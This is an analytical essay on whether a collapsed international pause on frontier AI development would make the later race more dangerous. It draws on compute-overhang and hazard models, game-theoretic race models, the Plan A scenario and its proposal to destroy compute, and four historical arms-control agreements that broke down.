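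Overhangs may be rare because governments seldom lift a ban completely. American scientists halted all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and the following year they replaced the halt with strict guidelines. A ban also drives investors and researchers into other fields, and suppliers of the key input lose a customer. These are good reasons to doubt that AI would leap ahead after a long domestic moratorium. They are weaker if the United States leaves an agreement because it suspects China of cheating. Both governments would then want their companies to resume work at full speed, and would probably fund them if investors hesitated.

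### When a month of pause is worth having

A pause leads to a faster restart, but researchers also learn during it. Gan's model includes both effects and covers the takeoff, the period from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the risk is 75 percent, a figure from the AI Futures Project that corresponds to a cumulative hazard (H) of 1.386. Three quarters of that hazard falls in the last three months, when the most capable models arrive and progress is fastest.

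Suppose that developers resume after a pause exactly where they stopped and at the same pace. Let g be the safety knowledge gained in a month of pause, R the hazard still ahead, and h the state hazard of waiting for that month. The month saves

gR − h

of hazard, and it is worth having whenever this is positive. At the start of the takeoff, g is 0.086, which means that a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. R is 1.386 and h is only 0.00235, because the first models are not yet very dangerous. The month saves 0.117, and the benefit is about fifty times the cost.

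Later months of the same pause help less because less hazard remains. Twelve months are worth about 7.5 times as much as the first month alone, and they lower H from 1.386 to 0.511 and the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan chose the value of g so that a 12-month pause would produce 40 percent, the AI Futures Project's example figure for good regulation, so this result is not evidence that pauses work. Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe.

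The formula is still useful for thinking about collapse. It implies that if the pause breaks down after six months instead of twelve, the risk falls to about 57 percent, which is half the benefit of the full pause.

The value of waiting depends on when the wait begins. As the takeoff proceeds, h rises because the existing models grow more dangerous, and R falls because less remains to be done. Waiting a month for ordinary safety research stops being worthwhile at month 15.9. If companies move their research compute into safety, they learn 2.16 times as fast, and waiting remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If they use all their compute to serve customers, they learn half as fast, and waiting remains worthwhile only until month 14.8.

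This seems to contradict Bostrom's view that a pause adds most safety late in development, and Amodei's view that today's models can teach researchers far more than the models of 2023 could. Gan tests their idea by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff. Pausing at the start is still best, because later pauses leave too much unprotected. If half of the early knowledge also goes out of date, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves to month 9.2, but pausing then is only about three percentage points better than pausing immediately. However, the model begins with AI that already automates coding, so even a pause at its start would count as late by the standards of 2023.

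### What extra compute does by itself

Developers do not resume at their old pace after a pause if compute has kept growing. To isolate the effect of the extra compute, Gan considers a pause in which safety researchers learn nothing. Even this pause lowers the risk in the model.

As in Gan's other model, compute quadruples over a 12-month pause, which doubles the speed of research. If the pause comes at the start of the takeoff, the wait adds 0.0282 of hazard (12 months at 0.00235 per month). When development resumes, it goes twice as fast as it would have at the same level of capability without the pause. This speedup shrinks as developers catch up, because compute has had less extra time to grow by the time they reach each later level. By the end of the takeoff, they are moving 1.35 times as fast, and they finish about five months late.

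Because AI passes through each level more quickly after the pause, the world spends less time living with each dangerous model. This reduces state hazard by 0.201, while waiting adds 0.0282. Total hazard, H, therefore falls by 0.173, and the risk falls by 4.72 percentage points, from 75 to about 70 percent. A later pause removes about as much hazard afterwards but adds more while it lasts, because the world is living with a more dangerous model during the pause. If the pause begins after month 12.8, it raises the risk.

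On this account, a compute overhang is an advantage if the pause comes early enough. This result depends on Gan's assumption that step hazard per month is proportional to the speed of progress. If developers move twice as fast, each month carries twice the step hazard, but they need half as many months, so the total step hazard stays the same. Going faster therefore changes only the state hazard, which it always lowers. Taken literally, this means that if safety research achieved nothing, the world would be safer getting through the whole takeoff in a day than in 18 months, which very few people on either side of the debate believe.

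Gan uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's (2026) method of separating the risk that comes with time from the risk that comes with progress, and cites their warning that faster catch-up could add risk if hazard rises more than in proportion to speed. There are good reasons to think it might. A company that trains a new model every month has less time to study each one than a company that trains two a year, and it may build the next model with the help of one whose faults nobody has found. Outsiders, including regulators, also have less time to react.

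### If speed itself is dangerous

Gan does not calculate that case, but the figures above are enough to do so. If step hazard per month rises with the square of speed, developers who move twice as fast face four times the hazard each month for half as many months, so the same gain in capability carries twice the step hazard.

Step hazard is 0.693, half of the original hazard. After the 12-month pause, progress is between 1.35 and 2 times as fast at every level, so the step hazard rises by at least 35 percent, or 0.245. The pause itself reduced hazard by only 0.173, so H ends up at least 0.072 higher than without a pause, and the risk rises to at least 77 percent. Accounting for where in the takeoff the danger lies gives about 78 percent. The calculation squares speed, but any power above about 1.75 would make this pause harmful.

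But nobody learns anything during this pause. The table applies Gan's formulas to 12-month pauses at the start of the takeoff, varying the amount of safety research. Without a pause, the risk is 75 percent in every case.

| Safety research during the pause | Compute frozen | Compute grows, step hazard proportional to speed | Compute grows, step hazard rises with the square of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
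| Achieves nothing | 76% | 70% | 78% |
| Continues at its usual rate | 40% | 52% | 59% |
| Takes over the compute used for capability research | 15% | 20% | 24% |

If safety research works about as well as Gan assumes, a pause lowers the risk a great deal, even if speed is dangerous and the restart is fast. The overhang removes part of this benefit (12 to 19 of the 35 points in the second row), partly because a faster takeoff gives researchers less time to learn during it. An overhang makes the pause a net harm only if safety research achieves little and step hazard rises steeply with speed.

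The two conditions could easily occur together. If researchers need the newest models to make progress, a pause that freezes the models may also slow the research. Companies might also use their freed compute to serve paying customers, as the AI Futures Project's stopgap allows, in which case learning in Gan's model continues at half its usual rate. So the terms of the pause matter as much as its length. A government that wants some benefit to survive a collapse should require the safety research from the first day, because it cannot make up the missed research afterwards.

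In a planned restart, developers who resume with four times the compute could keep to the old pace by using an eighth of it for capability research instead of half. This would give the results in the first column of the same table and leave the rest of the compute for safety work or customers. Gan calls this replaying the original path. It requires a regulator who still has authority when the pause ends, and a collapse removes that authority.

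The model includes no rival, assumes that companies obey the pause, and excludes any danger after the takeoff is complete. It also covers a pause of only one year, and compute could grow much more over a longer one.

### Freezing the chips as well

A pause could avoid the problem by stopping the growth of compute. Besides limiting training, governments would limit the production of AI chips or the construction of data centres. If the agreement collapsed, companies would restart with roughly the chips they had when they stopped. Secret projects would also have less compute.

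The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project uses for its forecasts, gives a rough idea of how much AI progress depends on new chips. In one run, AI fully automates coding in 2030 and reaches superintelligence 1.33 years later. If the compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027 but research otherwise continues, AI does not fully automate coding until 2039 and takes well over five more years to reach superintelligence. In the model, about 70 percent of the growth in research effort comes from compute for experiments, and most of the rest comes from more researchers.

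The length of the delay depends a good deal on when the freeze starts. If compute stops growing at the start of 2029 instead, automated coding arrives in March 2031, only about a year late, because companies already own most of the chips they need by then. Going from automated coding to superintelligence still takes about four years, three times as long as without the freeze.

This is a freeze on chips without a pause on research, so it shows how slowly AI might advance even after a ban on training collapsed, as long as chips stayed scarce. They might not stay scarce for long, because a government that abandoned the ban would probably drop the limit on chips too. But its companies would need time to build factories and data centres, which would give everyone else some time to respond.

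Some people would rather restrict the supply of compute than pause software. The AI Futures Project has published a scenario for an agreement, and in the discussion of it, a contributor from Lightcone, whose staff worked on the scenario, suggests restricting compute heavily while leaving researchers free to improve algorithms. The contributor thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. But better algorithms would make this limit less effective, just as they would a cap on training compute, and developers might eventually be able to train dangerous AI on hardware that nobody is counting.

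### Why Plan A keeps building chips

The best-known proposal for an agreement does the opposite by having the United States and China hold back software at the point where AI could begin to improve itself rapidly, while letting compute grow enormously. This is *AI 2040: Plan A*, the deal that Friedman criticises, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. It aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal.

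More compute can make AI safer at a given level of ability. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives the example of a very large model that reasons in plain text, which people can read and monitor. A smaller model might match its ability by reasoning in "neuralese", an internal code that people can't read. With enough chips, developers can run the larger, readable model. They can also run vast numbers of AIs about as capable as the best human researchers to work on alignment.

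The scenario also includes Plan S, in which the world shuts down frontier development to try to gain decades. Astral Codex Ten gives reasons to doubt that such a deal would last, and therefore to make progress while it does. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Any chips a state had hidden would keep running throughout a halt. Chips and algorithms would keep improving until an ordinary university could train a dangerous model, and then no inspection regime would work.

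Astral Codex Ten says that if the parties did nothing for fifty years, they would probably be back where they started. But researchers could keep studying existing models during a halt, and what they learned would outlast the agreement. Plan A is better only if more capable AI speeds up that research enough to justify the danger of having that AI. In the discussion published by the AI Futures Project, one Plan A author calls Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

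### How large the overhang becomes

Plan A's collapse would be alarming mainly because of how many chips the world would have by then. According to Forethought, the world's compute in the scenario grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and about another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. By that estimate, if the deal failed in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 times as fast as without the deal, so a process that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If it failed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast, and the same process would take less than a day.

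Unused algorithms could build up during a pause, as chips could. Under Plan A, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A state that broke the agreement could start using all the forbidden ones at once. By the late 2030s, several countries and many companies would have the means to do so, compared with only a few in 2030.

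These speed-ups are much larger than those in Gan's one-year pause. If step hazard rises with the square of speed, an explosion 25 times as fast makes each gain in capability 25 times as dangerous. Three years of safety research at Gan's usual rate would make models about 22 times safer, or about 800 times safer if safety research also took over the compute for capability research. Some of this gain would be lost because researchers would have almost no time to learn once the explosion began, and no one knows whether safety research can keep up such a rate for three years. Plan A therefore depends on its research improving safety faster than its chips add danger.

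How much harm a collapse does also depends on what would have happened without the deal. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion is 99 percent likely to kill everyone anyway, making it 100 times faster can hardly make matters worse. But suppose that a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and that the risk of extinction was only 10 percent. The deal would have supplied the missing compute, and its collapse could cause a disaster that the world would probably have avoided. The safer people think the default course is, the more reason they have to fear an overhang.

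### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

The AI Futures Project has warned that compute left unused under an agreement could bring "a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves". To address this, Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country places its chips where the other can destroy them. Forethought describes a version in which American data centres are in Mongolia, and their chips stop working unless China keeps sending them an encrypted message. China's data centres are in Canada and depend on messages from the United States. If either country detects cheating, it stops the messages and destroys the other's data centres, and the other does the same in return.

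The two countries would still have some chips in storage, about as many as they had before the deal. If the destruction worked as intended, the collapse of Plan A would leave the world with roughly the compute of 2030 and several years of additional safety research. Judging by Gan's model, that would be clearly better than never having tried Plan A.

Destroying a cheating country's data centres might not work as intended, mainly because it could take too long. A delay of a few days matters a great deal if the intelligence explosion takes two weeks or less. The cheating country could copy its new model and research out of the data centres before they were destroyed, and start the next race ahead. It might also have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism, or sent troops to defend the sites. Forethought suggests keeping each country's armed forces well away from its own data centres, but the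 arrangement becomes harder once a third power catches up. If Europe's chips were within China's reach, for example, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

Even a country that could act in time might decide not to. Nuclear deterrence is a misleading comparison because it succeeds when fear of retaliation prevents an attack. That fear would also discourage China from destroying American data centres, since it would then lose its own, but Plan A depends on China going ahead. China's losses would be certain and enormous, and the destruction might not even improve its position in the race. To prevent a quick recovery, both countries would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

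A government would do this only if it was firmly convinced that the alternative was worse. The remedy is therefore weakest against political reversal. If a new president withdraws because the danger seems exaggerated, that president would not want any chips destroyed, and the Chinese government would have to decide at once whether to wreck both economies over a change of policy in Washington. Forethought considers handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems, which would bomb the data centres as soon as they detected a violation. This would make the threat more believable but a false alarm far more damaging.

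False alarms are a serious possibility. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, observes that radar can detect a missile launch and that each nuclear power knows the other can see it. There is no equivalent for AI, and experts would probably disagree about whether an advance was dangerous. A government might also use the threat for other purposes. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by triggering the destruction when nobody had cheated, and both governments would consider this before signing.

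The critique's main complaint is that the plan offers almost no options between argument and destruction. When the two sides disagree about a new training method in the scenario, the presidents phone each other, bargain and threaten. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* includes a reply from one of the scenario's authors, who would welcome a better procedure but maintains that even this rough arrangement is better than no deal. That may be true while the deal lasts, but if it collapses and nobody destroys anything, the overhang remains.

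Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A but leans towards the opposite order, in which governments would first ban new chip factories and data centres and let AI improve slowly through software. The drawbacks are that software is easier to steal than chips, so more of the progress would reach secret projects, and that developers would have to deal with unreadable reasoning sooner. But this choice is easier to reverse. If the software route proved too dangerous, the parties could build more chips, although it would take a while. If they built the chips first and then found that they could not rely on each other to destroy them, they would have to give up some of the most valuable property in the world to undo the mistake.

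## Whether rivals race harder after an agreement fails

Extra compute would speed up AI development after a collapse even if nobody's motives had changed. A failed agreement may also change motives and lead governments and companies to take risks they would have refused before. This might happen because the trailing side has narrowed the gap, because each side trusts the other less, or because each has learned how much AI matters. Any of these can happen without the others, and each could make rivals more careful under some conditions.

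How much harder rivals can race depends on how hard they are racing already. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, limited only by money and physical constraints. If that is right, the collapse of an agreement can add little speed beyond what the new chips allow, and most of the damage would come from developers neglecting safety.

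### A narrower gap

The usual argument that close races are dangerous goes back to a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

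Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can win only by cutting its safety to Δ below the leader's. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower holds back as long as losing is worth at least as much to it as winning, so the leader can afford a safety level of

s = Δ / e

or full safety if Δ is larger than e. With a gap of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. Halving the gap raises that chance to 60 percent. Raising enmity to 0.8 and leaving the gap alone raises it to 50 percent, and doing both raises it to 75 percent. These inputs are invented, but they show how strongly the two changes reinforce each other in this model.

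The argument applies only if the pause narrowed the gap. A pause that both sides observe does not narrow it, even though growing compute shortens the follower's catch-up time. The gap does narrow if one country pauses alone or its rival cheats, but the leader may soon recover its lead. In Gan's simulation it does so even after being deceived for the full three years, because once the two are equally capable, the follower has nothing left to copy and its own research runs at only about 13 percent of the leader's pace. The leader would find it much harder to pull away from a follower with as much compute.

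A pause could also give more contenders time to reach the frontier. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026) explains that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had stayed out, so the firm may as well try to win.

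In the same model, the danger from a compute overhang depends on how many firms are racing. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because some of the extra resources go into safety, but with many firms it makes AGI more dangerous. A pause between two leaders would therefore be riskier to attempt if other countries or companies could use it to catch up.

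In other models, a narrow gap can make restraint easier. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at its own steady pace (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*). Disaster is possible only while the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research. A firm that is barely ahead gives up little by waiting for safety research and its rival to catch up, unlike a firm with a long lead. This fits Roussel and colleagues' finding that evenly matched states need the least fear to want a moratorium.

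Hostility may decide which of these effects is stronger. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), two states choose between deploying a risky technology now and waiting until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the trailing state does not risk deploying early, and the danger rises when it catches up. But a very hostile state that is not far behind will take that risk to win, so the danger falls when it catches up. Hostility can therefore make a narrower gap safer, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model, distrust and a narrow gap make each other worse.

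Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can raise the total risk, because states are more willing to deploy a powerful version of a technology early when it is safer. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the risk, and hostile rivals reach that level sooner. States might therefore use some of the safety knowledge from a collapsed pause to deploy more powerful systems earlier.

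There is a little experimental evidence that people take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but each unsafe choice raised that player's risk of a setback. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that cautious people would play more safely, but the data supported neither prediction.

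In the experiment, players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The effect is shaky, barely reaching statistical significance in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and missing it in another (p = 0.113). The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI developer puts everyone at risk.

An agreement also changes what rivals know about the gap between them, because inspectors have to look at what each side has. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this knowledge can raise the risk of disaster, because a team that cannot tell how close the race is has less reason to take risks. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows its own or the other's capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both.

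*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result. Rivals compete less after learning that they are far apart, but may cut corners to win if they learn that they are close. Inspections before a collapse are therefore most likely to do harm when the rivals are close but each had believed it was far ahead or far behind.

### Less trust

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine two firms that would each like to stop if the other did. Each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops, and it learns only after a delay whether the rival has stopped. A firm that stops first may lose ground to a rival that never does.

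The paper's formulas and example values give the following results if news of a stop takes two periods to arrive on average.

| Chance each firm gives that its rival is willing to stop | What happens in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both race until disaster strikes |
| 9% to 17% | Either willing firms stop at once, or both race until disaster strikes |
| 20% | Two willing firms race forever with a probability of at most 71% |
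| 30% | The same probability is at most 24% |
| 50% | The same probability is at most 4% |

In this example, losing trust matters a great deal only when it leaves very little trust. A collapse that cut trust from 80 to 50 percent would change almost nothing, while a cut from 30 to 8 percent would make the race certain. The example assumes that racing is very dangerous, which gives both firms a strong reason to stop. It also assumes that stopping is permanent, although firms can restart after any real pause. When they can, Fudenberg and Koh expect that the threat of restarting could support either longer races or earlier stops.

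Faster news of a rival's stop doesn't always help, because a firm that expects to hear quickly is tempted to keep racing until it has confirmation. If both firms wait, neither stops. When each firm gives its rival about an 8 percent chance of being willing to stop, moderately fast news rules out the equilibrium in which both stop at once, and only much faster news makes stopping possible again. Better monitoring therefore won't necessarily overcome the distrust that follows a failed agreement.

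A collapse lowers trust only if each side learns something new from it. If the United States withdrew after an election, China would learn that American promises may not outlast a president, which it probably suspected already. The United States would learn more if inspectors found a large hidden training site in China. A false alarm could be the most damaging case, because each side would believe that the other had acted in bad faith. But two countries that had spent those years racing openly would not have built much trust either.

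A reputation for breaking promises can do harm later. UChicago Harris reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to a slower and safer course leads its rivals to slow down as well. A government that has just abandoned an agreement would find it harder to make such a commitment. The experiment gives similar evidence, since in its fullest analysis the odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were about 1.8 times as high after an unsafe choice by the rival. But this is a reaction to the previous round, so it is little evidence of how long governments hold a grudge.

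The threat of a race after a breakdown also helps hold an agreement together. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can keep to the pace of safety research because both know that any departure will start a permanent race. In one of the paper's examples, two equally advanced firms each get a payoff of 0.40 if both keep to that pace and 0.345 if both race. A firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races gets 0.345 by racing too, and 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing. It therefore races, though both firms would have preferred that neither race.

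That permanent race is no worse than the one the firms could have had from the beginning, since racing was always a possible equilibrium in this example. If they would have raced without an agreement, its failure puts them back in that race with more safety research done, so they face less risk at any given capability. The model leaves out resentment and growth in compute. A collapse does more harm than racing from the start only if rivals come out of it able to move faster, or willing to take risks they would not have taken in an ordinary race.

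### A clearer view of what is at stake

Campaigning for a pause, negotiating one and inspecting data centres all signal to political leaders that AI could decide the balance of power. A leader who had regarded AI as one industry among many might leave the talks wanting to win the race. The economics paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into three parts: impatience, each developer's neglect of the danger it creates for others, and the contest over who gets the prize. Raising the perceived prize strengthens the contest, which could reduce safety.

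But leaders would also learn about the danger from the same talks. A RAND report on the AGI race treats the decision to accelerate as a balance between the perceived advantage of moving first and the perceived risks. A failed agreement can change either perception.

Fudenberg and Koh's formulas show how close the two lessons can be. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a share of the fastest possible AI development. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own progress and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. If the risk has a constant rate λ whenever AI is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

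- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot keep up lasting restraint.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, restraint is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.
- Between the cutoffs, both are possible.

With *g* at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. A perceived risk of 0.9 lies between them, so either outcome is possible. If the firms came to believe that AI was over 40 percent more profitable than they had thought, putting α above 2.8, racing would be the only possible outcome. If they instead came to believe that the risk was 12 percent higher, they would no longer both race indefinitely.

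Danger that is already present can weaken the second lesson. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, the risk persists after firms stop, as it does with state hazard. Firms are then deterred by how much further progress would increase the risk, so a high but steady risk does not stop them. Firms that already face severe danger also have less of a future to protect, so they care less about adding to the danger. A government that left failed talks convinced that catastrophe was likely whatever it did might take more risks.

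The claim also requires that leaders had not already understood the stakes. That might have been true of many governments in 2023, when campaigners proposed a six-month pause. It is much less likely to be true of the United States and China today, if Ferguson is right that they are already racing. A smaller power that had paid little attention to AI could still learn about the stakes from seeing the two largest powers negotiate over it.

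### When one side keeps its own limits

After a collapse, a government might keep some limits on its own companies, but this can be more dangerous than a full race. Gan simulates and compares several domestic rules that the leading country adopts while the follower keeps racing. A risk ceiling slows development just enough to hold the monthly hazard at a fixed level. A lag on research models requires companies to do their AI research with a model that is some months old, much like the speed limit that Amodei proposes.

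| Rule in the leading country | Risk from the leader's AI if it had no rival | Global risk with the follower racing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 80% |
| Risk ceiling | 65% | 97% |
| Lag on research models | 68% | 87% |

Both rules slow AI development mostly late in the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous. The leader therefore spends a long time near the top of the range, which gives the follower time to catch up with its own, less safe AI. The follower's contribution to the global risk rises from 13 percentage points in the race to 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the lag.

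Spreading the delay over the whole takeoff works much better. If the leader uses 5 percent of its compute for capability research and 25 percent for safety throughout, the global risk falls to 41 percent. A government that wanted to stay careful after an agreement collapsed would therefore do better to slow down early and steadily than to wait for a danger threshold.

These results depend on Gan's assumption that the danger ends when either country completes its takeoff, for instance because the winner can stop the loser's AI from doing harm. If each country's AI instead stays dangerous until that country completes its own takeoff, the risk in a full race is 99 percent. It stays at 99 percent under the ceiling and falls to 97 percent under the lag, so neither rule increases it.

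### Four agreements that broke down

No AI agreement has collapsed, so the nearest evidence comes from arms control.

| Agreement | What it limited | How it ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961 | All nuclear tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 | 175 American and Soviet tests in 1962, compared with 111 in 1958 |
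| Naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) | Battleships and battlecruisers: 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 35,000 for any one ship | Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936 | In 1937 Japan began the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons |
| US–North Korea Agreed Framework, 1994 | North Korea's production of plutonium | American-led oil deliveries stopped and North Korea expelled inspectors in late 2002 | Six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 |
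| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Uranium enrichment to 3.67 percent and a stockpile of 300 kg | The United States withdrew in May 2018 | Enrichment to 60 percent from April 2021, with about 440 kg at that level by June 2025 |

In every case, the activity the agreement limited later exceeded its earlier level or the agreed limit. One would expect this whether the failed agreements made the races worse or had merely held back races that were coming anyway.

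### Nuclear tests and the treaty of 1963

The nuclear test moratorium rested on separate promises, with no treaty or inspectors. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing during the Berlin crisis and carried out 59 tests in the last four months of 1961. One of them, at about 50 megatons, is still the largest man-made explosion. The Soviet Union must have prepared such a series while the moratorium was in force. The United States resumed its own tests within two weeks of the Soviet resumption.

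Whether the moratorium reduced testing depends on which earlier year is used for comparison. The three countries carried out 246 tests from 1959 to 1962, all of them after August 1961. Four years at the 1957 rate of 55 tests would have produced 220, while four years at the 1958 rate of 116 would have produced 464. The 1958 figure is inflated because all three hurried to finish tests before the moratorium began. The size of the later explosions also counts against the moratorium, since more than half of the explosive power of all atmospheric nuclear tests came in the sixteen months after it ended.

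The strongest argument for the moratorium is the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the same three countries signed in August 1963, after the surge. The treaty forbids tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and none of the three has tested a weapon in the atmosphere since. Negotiators finished the text in less than two weeks, partly because diplomats and scientists had spent the previous five years in Geneva working out which kinds of test each side could detect. Those talks opened the day the American and British suspension began and continued after it ended.

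The United States and the Soviet Union reached the 1963 test ban treaty despite their distrust, but the distrust affected its terms. The talks had repeatedly stalled over how many inspections the Soviet Union would accept to check for underground tests, so the treaty left those tests out and banned only tests that could be detected from abroad. That allowed both countries to keep testing, and each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. Fallout dropped sharply, but both countries kept developing new warheads.

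The collapse may have helped bring about the treaty, since fallout from the renewed tests alarmed the public. But the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both governments, and nobody can separate its effect from that of the earlier talks. The case at least shows that a lasting agreement can follow a broken pause within two years.

### Battleships

Before the Washington treaty, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning battle fleets they could barely afford. The navy took about a third of the Japanese government's budget in 1921. The treaty made the three countries scrap or cancel dozens of large ships, and it prevented a race in battleships for almost fifteen years. Some of the competition moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but there was no limit on their number until 1930.

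Japan gave the two years' notice that the naval treaty required before leaving. The race that followed also had other causes. Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937, and Germany was rearming. The strongest defence of the treaties is therefore that they saved their members a great deal of money and spared them one dangerous rivalry, and that a war over China would have led to naval building even without them.

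The best argument on the other side is that an agreement can reduce trust while it is still in force, if one party believes it locks in an inferior position. Many Japanese officers considered their lower limit an insult, and their anger strengthened the faction that wanted to leave. Friedman expects China to feel the same way about an AI deal that preserved America's lead.

The treaties also show that a formal ratio can understate the gap in what rivals are able to build. They allowed Japan three fifths of the American tonnage, more than it could have sustained in an open race. Between 1941 and 1944, the United States completed ten new battleships and Japan two. As in Gan's simulation, the side with more resources pulled ahead once both were free to build.

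### North Korea and Iran

Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea shut down its one working plutonium reactor and stopped building two larger ones. In return it was to get 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and, eventually, two reactors less suited to making bombs. The arrangement broke down after the United States accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. North Korea then extracted plutonium from about 8,000 used fuel rods stored at the reactor site throughout the freeze. The rods held enough plutonium for perhaps half a dozen bombs.

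Critics say that the deal gave North Korea oil and time while it pursued uranium enrichment. The best reply is that North Korea never finished its two larger reactors, which American officials had estimated could produce enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. After eight years of neglect, they were not worth completing. Without the deal, North Korea, which eventually tested six bombs, might have had a far larger arsenal much sooner.

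The Iran deal required Iran to give up more of what it had already accumulated. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and removed roughly two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. American officials estimated that this lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. When the United States withdrew, inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran stayed within the limits for another year.

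North Korea could use its stored fuel rods within months, whereas Iran did not return to the 20 percent enrichment it had reached before its deal until 2021. The rods were an overhang much like the one idle chips would create. The contrast supports removing or destroying such stocks at the start of an agreement, when both sides still want a deal, rather than counting on someone to destroy them at the end.

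Iran then went well beyond its earlier programme. By 2023 it could have produced the material for a bomb in less than two weeks, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites. This is the clearest of the four examples of a party pushing harder after a collapse than before the agreement. It is also the best evidence that broken promises reduce trust, because in talks about reviving the deal, Iran demanded guarantees that no later American president would abandon it again, which no president could give.

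It is uncertain whether the Iran nuclear deal left the world worse off than no deal. Iran had gone from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013, despite heavy sanctions. Without the deal, it might have reached 60 percent enrichment, or a war, several years earlier. The strongest argument for the deal is that it secured more than three years of verified limits, while the strongest against it is that Iran might never have enriched to 60 percent if it had not had an American withdrawal to protest.

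### The limits of the historical evidence

There are only four cases, and they differ in almost every respect. Two involved rivals racing each other with the same weapons. In the other two, a great power tried to stop a much weaker state from getting weapons it already had itself, so those two cases offer little evidence about what happens when the gap between competitors narrows. None of the four tests the claim that failed talks reveal how important a technology is, because every government involved already knew what battleships and nuclear weapons could do.

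The central worry about AI is that developers in a hurry will build something they cannot control. The counts of tests, tons and kilograms also don't measure that kind of carelessness, only how hard states pushed. Fallout comes closest to the danger from AI, since the testing countries knowingly imposed it on everyone. But it built up gradually and they could measure it, whereas a single reckless step in AI development might leave nobody able to change course.

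People remember agreements that ended in a crisis and forget those that lapsed quietly, so a list of famous failures will make collapse look more dangerous than it usually is. A worsening relationship can also cause both the collapse and the race. The Berlin crisis gave the Soviet Union reasons to test nuclear weapons, and Japan's plans in China gave it reasons to build warships, so some of what followed each breakdown would have happened even if there had been no agreement. The record can also make agreements look more effective than they were, because rivals tend to sign them when they are already willing to show some restraint, and they might have shown some of it anyway. In that case the agreements contributed less to the quiet years, and the harm from their collapse matters more in judging whether they helped overall.

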